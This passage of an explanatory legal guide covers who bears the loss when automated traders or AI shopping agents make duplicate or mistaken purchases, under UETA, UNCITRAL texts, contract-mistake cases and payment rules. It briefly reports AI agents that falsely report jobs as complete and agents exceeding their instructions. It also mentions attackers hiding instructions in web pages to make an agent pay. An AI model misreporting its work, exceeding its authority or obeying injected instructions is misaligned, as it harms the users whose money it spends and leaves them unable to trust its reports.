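In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades of roughly 100 shares each, in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

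Nearly all the trades stood. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported that day in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price was at least 30% away from the opening price. The SEC later identified 37 stocks whose prices had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so even a large distortion usually wasn't enough to undo a trade.

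Each trade was complete on its own. Knight's computer had offered to buy or sell a number of shares at a price, and someone had accepted. The people who accepted could not have known that Knight had already filled its customer's order. Knight's error gave some of them better prices and others worse ones.

Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, defended the decision not to go beyond the existing rules on cancelling trades. In a statement that August, described in CMS's *SEC* (2012), she said those rules gave the market certainty. She later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Cancelling more trades would have taken completed deals away from people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom may already have resold the shares.

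Knight's customers had ordered only a small part of what the router traded. The surplus went into one of Knight's own accounts, and Knight bore the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards. A traveller whose agent buys too many tickets has no intermediary to absorb the loss, because the agent normally buys in her name and with her card.

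An idempotency key wouldn't have helped, because the router was sending new orders, not repeats of an earlier one. Only Knight's own systems had the information that the customers' orders were already filled.

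## When a mistaken or partial deal can be set aside

The traveller can sometimes cancel a contract that binds her. If her agent has bought the $620 flight twice, she needs a rule that lets her *avoid* the second contract, which means cancelling its effect after it has formed.

Some of these rules protect people who press the wrong key on a website. The general law of mistake covers more kinds of error, but it usually helps only if the other side knew or should have known about the error. European consumers can also return many online purchases without giving a reason.

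### The American rule for slips on a website

Suppose a man wants one concert ticket but types 11, and the website charges him at once without showing him the order. Section 10(2) of UETA lets him set the purchase aside if he meets its conditions. It covers an error "made by the individual" while he deals with another person's electronic agent. The seller's ordering software is such an agent, and it gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, so he meets the first two conditions.

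He has to meet three more conditions once he learns of the error. He must promptly tell the seller that he made a mistake and did not intend to be bound. He must take reasonable steps to return the tickets, or destroy them if the seller prefers. He also can't have used them or received any benefit from them.

In its comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls this last condition the most important. A buyer who has received information can't undo the purchase by sending it back, because he has already benefited from having access to it. He also loses the right to undo the purchase if what he bought changes in value before his first opportunity to return it. An airline might use that point against a passenger who reports an error the night before departure, when the seat is hard to resell.

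A seller can keep most sales outside the rule by showing customers a confirmation screen, which gives them a chance to correct the order. But the seller can't remove the protection in its terms, because section 10(4) forbids varying it by agreement. A notice that all sales are final therefore has no effect on a buyer who meets the rule's conditions.

### Whose error counts

The drafters had in mind a person using a seller's machine, but two recent commentaries extend the rule to people whose own software does the buying. The Future of Privacy Forum reads UETA as letting individuals avoid purchases by their agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, part of a Stanford series on "transactional agents", tell providers that customers can reverse a purchase if the agent offered no way to correct it. They add that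 the legal effects are "largely untested".

That reading does not fit easily with the words "made by the individual". According to the drafters' comments, section 10(2) is limited to human error, and an error that results from the electronic agent is a "system error" governed by the law of mistake. The drafters were probably thinking of the seller's machine, but in another of their examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets and his own computer turns the order into 1,000. They call this a "change" rather than an "error", such as typing 1,000 by accident, and section 10(2) covers only errors.

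The traveller could reply that if her agent's acts count as hers, its errors should too. Even if a court agreed, she would have to show that the airline's website gave no chance to correct the order. Many websites show a review page before payment, and her agent would have clicked through it. The two commentaries avoid this difficulty by looking for the review step in the buyer's agent. But then the airline could lose a sale because software it neither wrote nor chose lacked a review step. That would put the loss on the wrong party, since the drafters wanted to encourage whoever *uses* an electronic agent to protect the people who deal with it.

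The position changes if the traveller herself makes the mistake, for example by telling her agent to buy two tickets when she means one. Section 10(2) covers errors a person makes in dealing with the agent of "another person", so it doesn't cover hers if the program is her own tool. She has a better argument if the provider acts as her legal agent, as Amazon says it does in Buy for Me, because the program then looks more like the provider's. Even then, section 10(2) only lets her avoid the message the other person received from her, which is her instruction to the provider. The airline received a separate order, so she might be released from her instruction and have a claim against the provider while the airline keeps its sale.

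| What happened | If only a human's error counts | If the commentaries are right |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent orders the flight twice on the airline's website | Section 10(2) doesn't apply, and the law of mistake decides | She can avoid the second ticket if her agent gave her no chance to stop it |
| She asks her agent for two tickets by accident | She has no remedy under section 10(2) if the agent is her tool, and perhaps one against the provider if it isn't | She can avoid the extra ticket if her agent gave her no chance to correct the instruction |

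In both rows, she would also have to give prompt notice, return the ticket and take no benefit from it.

#### An agreed check that one side skips

Section 10(1) covers errors by machines as well as people. It applies when the parties have agreed to use a "security procedure", which UETA defines to include a procedure for detecting errors in electronic records. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, and the procedure would have caught the error, the party that followed it can avoid the erroneous record.

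An agreement to use idempotency keys, the labels that let a service recognise a repeated request, could arguably qualify. Suppose an airline agrees to check keys but fails to do so, and issues two tickets when a traveller's agent sends two orders with the same key. The traveller would have a good case for avoiding the second ticket. This is an inference from the definition, and it would not help an agent that fills in an ordinary web form, because the parties have not agreed on such a procedure.

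Under section 10(3), "other law, including the law of mistake" governs all other errors. States can alter the model text when they adopt it. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, the version enacted in that state, omits the words "including the law of mistake". This probably makes little difference, since "other law" is wide enough to include mistake, but a user should check her own state's version.

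### Two international rules

Article 14 of UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) contains a similar rule for cross-border business. If a person makes an "input error" while dealing with another party's automated system, and the system offers no chance to correct it, she can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. To do so, she must notify the other party as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2005, and it has been in force since March 2013.

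Article 14 differs from UETA in several ways. A company can use it when an employee makes the error, because the right extends to the party for whom the person was acting. The parties can also agree to exclude it. And it clearly does not cover machine errors, because the explanatory note limits it to errors by a natural person, "as opposed to a computer or other machine".

Even a human error qualifies only if it is an input error rather than an error of judgment. Gabriel (2006), a member of the US delegation to the drafting group, draws this distinction in *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* and describes an input error as entering something other than what one meant to enter. Typing June 12 instead of June 21 is an input error, but deliberately booking June 12 and then learning that the conference is on June 21 is an error of judgment.

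The traveller couldn't use article 14 anyway, because the Convention excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes. Gabriel notes that this exclusion is absolute, so it applies even if the seller couldn't tell that the buyer was a consumer.

The Convention's drafters thought that the person for whom a system operates should generally be responsible for its errors, but that it might be unfair to hold her to a message she could not reasonably have anticipated. They left the problem to the courts.

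#### Unexpected actions

UNCITRAL (2025) returned to that problem in article 8 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The starting point is still that a party who uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. Article 8 makes an exception if two conditions are met:

- the party whose system acted "could not reasonably have expected the action"; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

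If both are true, the other party can't rely on the action. The traveller could use this to deny that a contract for the second flight exists.

According to the guide that accompanies the law, the first condition depends on what the principal could reasonably have expected in the circumstances, including the type of deal and any trade custom, rather than on what she actually expected. Information about how the system works may count against her, though the guide includes the caveat that she might not have understood it. The second condition can be met by proving either what the other party actually knew or what a reasonable person in its position would have known.

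Article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties, as well as systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It could therefore apply to an agent that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The attack would satisfy the first condition fairly easily. But the merchant may see only a normal order, and then the second condition fails.

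A user who wants to set aside a duplicate order may have trouble meeting the first condition. If providers warn users that agents sometimes order twice, or the problem becomes well known, she could reasonably have expected a duplicate, which would weaken her case.

Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the rest of the model law, and none appears to have adopted it. UNCITRAL's member states were divided over whether they needed it, since some feared it would interfere with domestic contract law. The parties to a contract can also agree to exclude it.

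### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known decision on mistakes in deals between computers is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. It made about 98% of the market-making trades, through a program that set its offers using prices from other exchanges.

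On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make some necessary changes to this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the old offers dwindled.

B2C2, another trader, used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange and couldn't run if there were none. Boonen had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which he called a deep price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When the exchange ran short of offers, B2C2's software began selling at the fallback price.

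Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The shortage of offers distorted the exchange's estimate of what it would cost them to repay, so the exchange automatically bought ether on their behalf "at the best available price". That price was B2C2's, and in 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. Quoine argued that the two buyers had traded by mistake, so the contracts were never valid. Four of the five judges rejected this defence and held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

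#### What counted as a mistake

Under Singapore's common law, one party's mistake makes a contract void only if it is about a term, such as the price, and the other party actually knows of the mistake. A false belief about the surrounding circumstances is not enough.

The majority found no mistake about a term. Both sides' programs had set the price and had worked exactly as their programmers intended. The buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

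The court relied on an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), that shows how strict this rule is. Statoil settled a claim for delays to a ship, but its employee had miscalculated the amount because he thought the ship had finished unloading on October 13, when it had finished on October 24. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing. The settlement still bound Statoil, because the unloading date was only a reason for agreeing and not one of its terms.

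#### Whose knowledge counted

The majority then asked whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, and a program can't know anything, so the judges looked at what Boonen, the programmer, had known from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They covered this whole period so that a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves his software running to exploit it can't claim ignorance.

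The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of such people. They found neither. He had twice lowered the price, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the contracts had formed.

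Singapore's courts can also set aside a contract under *equity*, a more flexible body of rules based on fairness. They can do this even if the other party only should have known of the mistake, as long as it also behaved unconscionably. The majority found that B2C2 had not behaved unconscionably.

#### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Any trader would have seen a serious error at once, as Boonen did. No third party had yet relied on the trades, and Quoine could reverse them without harming anyone.

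The majority considered this test artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so a court shouldn't imagine that either side had a final chance to do so. Mance also called the trial judge's approach artificial, which judged trades made in April 2017 by what the programmer had known when he wrote the software.

The majority's rule makes trades more certain, which matters on an exchange where the buyer may resell within seconds. Mance's test suits a shop or airline better, because a duplicate ticket usually stays in the buyer's account and the airline can cancel it without affecting anyone else. His test would also stop a merchant from avoiding the law of mistake by automating its sales.

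It isn't clear how the majority would deal with a language model. The majority's method assumes *deterministic* software, which always gives the same output for the same input, so that a court can trace the output back to the programmer's intentions. The traveller's agent may respond differently to the same messages. But if she claims to have made a mistake, the court has to ask what the *airline* knew, and the majority's method could work for that question because the airline's booking system is probably deterministic.

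It probably wouldn't help her, though. The court would ask whether the airline's programmers knew that only a mistaken customer would buy two seats on one flight in the same name. Some passengers do this deliberately, to have more room or to carry a cello.

### Mistake under American law

American law is more generous about the kind of mistake that counts. Stern and Greenwood set out the test in section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A party can avoid a contract for her own mistake if:

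- the mistake concerned a basic assumption on which she made the contract;
- it had a material effect that was bad for her;
- she doesn't bear the risk of the mistake; and
- the other party had reason to know of it, or it would be unconscionable to enforce the contract.

A basic assumption need not be a term of the contract. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. It might have a reason if the agent had noted on the booking that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas.

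The third condition is a serious obstacle for the traveller. Under section 154 of the Restatement, a party bears the risk if she knows her knowledge of the facts is limited but treats it as sufficient. An agent that resends an order after a timeout, without knowing whether the airline took the first one, arguably does this. An agent that first checked the list of bookings and found nothing has a better excuse, though a careful agent would also know that a late booking might not be listed yet.

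If the provider's terms of service make the user responsible for all her agent's purchases, the airline might cite them as evidence that she accepted the risk. She could answer that she made that promise to the provider, not the airline. Stern and Greenwood ask whether the risk of agents ignoring instructions is now so well known that people accept it just by using one. The question is unsettled, but if courts said yes, the law of mistake would give users of AI agents almost no protection.

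The fourth condition depends on the information available to the airline's system. According to UNCITRAL's explanatory note to the 2005 convention, awareness of a mistake is almost impossible to prove when the other side is a machine. But the Restatement requires only *reason* to know, which records can show. Two orders a minute apart with the same passenger, flight and card are suspicious, although passengers occasionally buy an extra seat for a large item such as a cello. If the airline already checks for matching bookings, as Duffel does for some hotel stays, the traveller can cite the alert as evidence.

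#### When only part of the trip fails

The law of mistake is much less useful for a half-booked trip. A mistake is a false belief about facts at the time of the contract, so a wrong prediction doesn't count. In the original example, the traveller got the flight and the room she wanted, and had only hoped that the car would follow.

She could argue that she was mistaken about an existing fact, because no car was available even when the agent bought the flight. But the airline and the hotel had no reason to know that she needed a car. Her argument would be a little stronger if the agent had mentioned the car in its hotel booking, in the same way as with the note about Texas. She would do better to look for a cancellation right.

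### Returning a purchase in the EU and the UK

Consumers in the EU and the UK who buy online usually have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. It doesn't matter who made a mistake, or whether anyone did. For goods, the period runs from delivery. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about this right, the buyer can have up to 12 more months.

Withdrawal is the simplest remedy for many duplicate orders. If an agent buys two identical tents in separate orders, the buyer has two contracts and can withdraw from one while keeping the other, though she may have to pay the return postage. The right has exceptions, including goods made to her specifications. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required businesses that sell through a website or app to provide an online withdrawal function, which an agent could presumably use if it noticed its own duplicate order.

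The main gap in the right to withdraw is travel. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's 2013 regulations on consumer contracts both exclude passenger transport, as well as hotel rooms, car hire and leisure services booked for a specific date or period. These exceptions exist because a hotel that holds a room for a guest may be unable to fill it if she cancels late. They cover every part of the traveller's trip, so she has only the cancellation rights that each company gives her.

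The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes law reforms, has developed principles and model rules for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. Their starting point is that an assistant's acts count as the consumer's own. Consumer law would still apply, so a user whose agent ordered two tents would have the same right to return one as if she had ordered both herself. The rules are proposals for legislators and don't bind any court.

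### Each route applied to the second ticket

The table assumes that the traveller is a consumer, that the airline has issued both tickets, and that she hasn't used the second.

| Route | Can she cancel the second ticket? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UETA section 10(2) | Probably not | Her agent made the error, and she didn't |
| UETA section 10(1) | Only if the airline skipped an agreed check | An ordinary website has no such agreement |
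| UN Convention, article 14 | No | It excludes consumers and machine errors |
| Model Law, article 8 | Possibly, where a country enacts it | The airline should perhaps have noticed the matching names |
| Mistake in Singapore or England | Unlikely | She was wrong about the circumstances, not a term |
| Mistake in the US | Possibly | She must show that she didn't take the risk and that the airline had reason to know |
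| EU or UK right to withdraw | No | It doesn't cover passenger transport |

Her position is stronger if the agent sent one order and the network delivered it twice. Neither she nor her agent ordered again, so the airline would find it harder to argue that she accepted the risk. She could also argue that she made only one offer. If so, the airline had nothing to accept when it issued the second ticket, and there is no second contract to avoid.

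Whichever argument she uses, she should tell the airline as soon as she finds the duplicate ticket, explain that it was bought in error and refuse to be bound by the purchase. She should not check in on the second ticket or ask to change its date, because an airline could treat either action as accepting a benefit from the purchase or approving it.

A US transport rule may help the traveller more than any of these doctrines. If she books at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold her reservation for 24 hours without payment or let her cancel within 24 hours without penalty. Many airlines offer the free cancellation, even on non-refundable fares. A traveller who notices two charges the next morning may still have time to cancel one booking. She may miss the deadline if she relies on her agent to report the duplicate, because the agents in Li's tests usually reported the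 job as complete.

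## Getting money back after the payment has gone

Cancelling a contract and getting the money back are separate matters. If the traveller's bank reverses the $540 hotel charge, the hotel can still sue her for whatever she owes. Even if the airline agrees that the second flight was a mistake, it holds her $620 until it sends a refund. When she disputes a charge, the bank looks mainly at whether she authorised the payment and whether the merchant supplied what it sold. Her chances of recovering the money also depend heavily on how the agent paid.

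### How easily each kind of payment reverses

A card payment has two stages. At *authorisation*, the merchant asks the bank that issued the card (the issuer) to approve an amount, and the issuer sets that amount aside as a hold. At *capture*, the merchant claims the money. Until then the merchant can release the hold, and an unclaimed hold lapses after a few days to about a month. Hotels and car-hire firms often delay capture, while airlines usually capture when they issue the ticket. If the car company has put two $210 holds on the traveller's card, a phone call may be enough to remove one.

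After capture, the money comes back only if the merchant sends a refund or the issuer forces one through a *chargeback*, in which it takes the money back from the merchant's bank under the card network's rules. The merchant can contest a chargeback with evidence. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days to start one, and they accept only certain grounds, such as fraud, non-delivery or a merchant processing one purchase twice. The last ground doesn't cover duplicate orders with separate ticket numbers, because they are two purchases.

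With a bank debit, the merchant pulls money straight from the customer's account. In the US, a consumer's bank has about 60 days to return an unauthorised debit, but a business customer's bank has only two banking days. A merchant that spots its own duplicate debit can reverse it within five banking days.

Wires and instant transfers are the hardest to reverse. The payer's bank pushes the money out and can then only ask for it back. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* presents "guaranteed finality" as something agents will look for in a payment system. That suits a merchant that wants certainty, but it is bad news for a customer whose agent has paid twice. (A blockchain transfer doesn't even have a bank to ask.)

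### When a bank payment counts as unauthorised

In the US, Regulation E protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, including by debit card, bank debit and most instant transfers. It doesn't cover ordinary wires or business accounts. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it.

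A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the *access device*, meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. If a woman lends her brother her debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $400, she is liable for the whole $400. She remains liable for his spending until she tells the bank that he may no longer use the account.

#### Is a software agent a "person"?

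A customer could argue that the exclusion can't apply to software. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither, so she never gave her card details to a person. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it, and if the program isn't a person, no other person did. The payment then looks like the customer's own, much as the order does under the rules of attribution.

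She might do better to point to the provider, which is an organisation and therefore a person. But if she gave the provider her card number or banking password, the exclusion seems to apply squarely to the provider, and she is liable when its agent overspends. Her case is strongest if the provider held only a token that she had approved for a single purchase. She could then argue that she never gave it the means to make a second purchase. The bank would reply that a token is also a "means of access", and that she chose to hand it over.

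So on either reading, a customer whose agent simply makes a mistake will probably lose. But suppose a criminal breaks into the provider's systems, copies her banking password and empties her account. She gave the password only to the provider, and the criminal had no authority from anyone, so the basic definition appears to cover his transfers. If an attacker instead hides instructions on a web page that make her own agent send the money, the case falls between mistake and theft. The bank would argue that the provider initiated the payment with credentials she supplied, and she would argue that the attacker initiated it.

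#### Limits and deadlines

If the transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* sets out three levels:

- up to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it;
- up to $500 if she reports it later than that;
- no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement that showed the first unauthorised one, until she reports it.

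In one of the CFPB's examples, a thief takes a card on Monday. The owner finds out that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief withdraws $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner is liable for $50 of the first withdrawal and $450 of the second, or $500 in total. If the thief had withdrawn the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the owner would be liable for only $150.

Her carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The bank can't raise them in its terms either, but it can choose to charge her less.

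The bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit-card purchases, if it provisionally credits the account. If it decides there was no error, it can take that credit back. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* explains that the bank must then honour cheques and regular payments, such as rent, for five business days without charging overdraft fees.

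### Credit cards and goods that never came

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which gives consumers more grounds for a dispute and caps their liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied *or apparent* authority, so a customer who gave someone her card may be bound by a purchase she didn't approve if it looked authorised to the merchant.

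In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), an airline company let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights but not for charter flights. He used it for charter flights anyway and charged about $89,000 to it. A federal appeals court held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no way to tell charter flights from the others. If courts apply the comparison to software, an agent with a valid card token and a private instruction to buy only one ticket is in much the same position as the pilot.

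Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute *billing errors*. These include charges for goods or services that she or her designee didn't accept, or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. She must write to the issuer within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge. The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge her letter and two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

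The traveller can dispute the charge for a hire car as a billing error if she has paid and the company has no car for her. She probably can't do the same if her agent booked a hotel for the wrong week, because the hotel was ready to provide the room for the week it sold.

If she has a claim against the merchant, such as breach of contract, she may also be able to raise it with the card issuer. She must first try to settle it with the merchant. The purchase must exceed $50 and generally have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, a test that is awkward to apply to online purchases. This right covers only the part of the price she hasn't yet paid off.

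Regulation E has no equivalent protection for undelivered goods, so a debit-card holder who never receives the hire car they paid for depends on the network's chargeback rules. This difference between credit and debit cards came up in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the two types of card give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase.

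### What banks and regulators said in 2026

The same panel noted that a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper told it to buy. A signed record of the shopper's instructions, known as a mandate, could show the bank what she asked for. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This has some appeal, because providers are better placed than customers or banks to fix the software. But it was one official's opinion, and the banks have been moving the loss onto customers.

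In October, Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase restricted agents' access to customer accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi still lets some outside services read account information, but not log in or make payments.

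New terms followed in November. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises TechCrunch's reporting that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, and that JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies. If an outside tool leaks a Citi customer's password, the customer is also responsible for what hackers do with it. The banks say they won't reverse payments that automated assistants make, by mistake or otherwise. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this extra liability. Wells Fargo issued a similar warning days later, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

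Some of these terms may be unenforceable. For an agent's ordinary mistakes, they mostly have the same effect as Regulation E's exclusion. But the clause on hackers looks open to challenge, because a bank can't use its terms to increase a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. Citi could argue that a customer who shares her password authorises whatever follows, but a court would have good reason to reject this, since it would extend "actual authority" to a thief she doesn't know.

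Regulators are looking at banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Until then, the federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

New York's financial regulator has shown more interest. In June its acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, spoke of unresolved risks when agents pay with a consumer's card. In *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie expects her department to hold the licensed bank or lender responsible, because the department can't regulate the software and doesn't supervise merchants. New York has proposed no such rule.

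Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes American Express as the only credit-card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. With other cards, the magazine compares an agent to a person who has borrowed the card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised.

### Europe and the UK

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a refund also depends on whether the payer consented. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer can bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or code, and more if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Regulation E is more forgiving because it doesn't count carelessness against her, but the directive gives her up to 13 months to report the payment. The UK has similar rules, with a limit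 of £35 instead of €50.

Under European law, a customer can ask for her money back within eight weeks if the merchant initiated the payment, she hadn't approved an exact amount, and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A user who gave her agent open-ended permission to pay might be able to use this right against a surprisingly large bill. It is less useful against a duplicate charge, where each payment is the normal price of a ticket.

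In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit-card issuer liable alongside the merchant for a breach of contract or misrepresentation, if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. If a customer's agent orders two tickets and the airline supplies both, the airline has not breached the contract or misrepresented anything, so the customer has no claim under section 75.

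### The second $620 charge

The table applies the US rules to the duplicate flight. In the second column the agent paid with the traveller's credit card, and in the third it sent an instant transfer from her bank account.

| Why she paid twice | Credit card | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent ordered two tickets | She can dispute the charge, but will probably lose if the agent had apparent authority and the airline issued both tickets | Her bank will probably treat it as authorised, so she needs a refund from the airline |
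| She placed one order, but the airline charged the card twice or the bank sent the transfer twice | She should get $620 back | The bank should correct its error and return $620 |
| A thief stole her details from the provider and bought the second ticket | She owes at most $50 | She probably owes at most $50 if she reports it in time, though her bank's terms may say otherwise |

In the first row, the credit card still gives her an advantage because she can hold back the $620 while the issuer investigates. After an instant transfer, the airline already has her money. If she doesn't make clear which ticket she is disputing, the airline may cancel the one she wants. Asking the airline for a refund first is usually quicker and avoids that risk.

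### When a business wire becomes final

Firms have fewer protections. In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most of their wire transfers. Suppose a firm's agent tells the firm's bank to wire $40,000 to a supplier, loses the bank's reply and sends the instruction again.

The firm can cancel the second instruction if its notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before the bank *accepts* the instruction by carrying it out. After that, the firm can cancel only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it. The firm has paid the supplier once the supplier's bank also accepts, typically when that bank receives the money or credits the supplier. The wire then discharges any debt it was meant to pay.

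Even then, section 4A-211 lets the supplier's bank agree to cancel a payment, but only if the payment was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone with no right to the money or paid too much. The bank doesn't have to agree. If it does, it can recover the money from the supplier only as far as the general law on mistaken payments allows.

A firm can protect itself better by agreeing on an error check with its bank in advance. Under section 4A-205, the firm doesn't have to pay for the second wire if it followed the agreed procedure, the bank didn't, and the procedure would have caught the duplicate. The bank then has to try to recover the money from the supplier. Checking idempotency keys could be the agreed procedure. The firm must still check its records, because it can owe the bank compensation if it doesn't report the error within a reasonable time, which can't exceed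 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment.

Article 4A is harsher on a firm whose agent goes beyond its instructions. If the bank checked the order in good faith using a commercially reasonable security procedure, the order generally counts as the firm's, even if nobody there approved it. An agent that holds the firm's credentials will pass that check. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a review of how Article 4A divides losses from fraudulent wires, but a mistaken payment by the firm's own agent isn't fraud.

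### Citibank's $900 million interest payment

The largest modern case on mistaken wires arose from a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank collected Revlon's payments on the loan and passed them to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, enough to pay off the entire loan. Nearly all of that money was Citibank's own.

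To pay this interest, Citibank's staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the amount borrowed) to an account inside the bank. This required changing three fields on the screen, but a contractor changed only one. A second contractor checked the entry and a Citibank manager gave final approval, and all three believed that the principal would stay in the bank. The software warned them that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount.

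Citibank found the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment firms kept about $500 million. They had good reason to want it, since Revlon was in serious financial trouble and the loan wasn't due until 2023.

Someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. Under a New York exception called *discharge for value*, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. New York's highest court applied this exception to a wire in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International* (1991), where a bank sent nearly $2 million to its customer's creditor after the customer had told it not to.

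In *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), the trial judge ruled for the lenders. They had received what Revlon owed them, to the cent. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to assume that a bank like Citibank had made an error of this size.

The federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), for two reasons. First, the lenders had enough warning that they should have asked questions. Revlon had not given the notice of early repayment that the loan agreement required, and it seemed unable to repay. The loan had been trading at a fraction of its face value. A careful lender would have contacted Citibank and learned the truth. Second, the exception protects only a creditor who is entitled to the money when it arrives, and this loan was not due for another three years. Citibank could therefore recover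 the money, two years after sending it and three months after Revlon filed for bankruptcy.

The second reason matters most for software that pays bills. If an agent pays a $40,000 invoice months early, the supplier can't rely on discharge for value, at least in New York. If it pays an overdue invoice that the firm had told it to hold back, the supplier may be able to keep the money. If it pays the same invoice twice, the first payment settles the debt, so the supplier has no claim to the second. The firm should be able to recover the second $40,000, though it may have to sue, and it may recover very little if the supplier has become insolvent.

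## Smart contracts and transfers that cannot be reversed

Citibank recovered its $500 million because it knew who held the money and a court could order them to return it. Money sent over a *blockchain*, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, is harder to get back. Once those computers have recorded a payment, no bank or other operator can recall it.

Some blockchains also hold programs, called *smart contracts*, that can receive money and pay it out. Anyone can run one by sending it a transaction, and it then follows its code even if its author no longer wants it to. A smart contract doesn't have to be a legal contract. It can be a wallet, a voting system or a game.

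### One transaction, all or nothing

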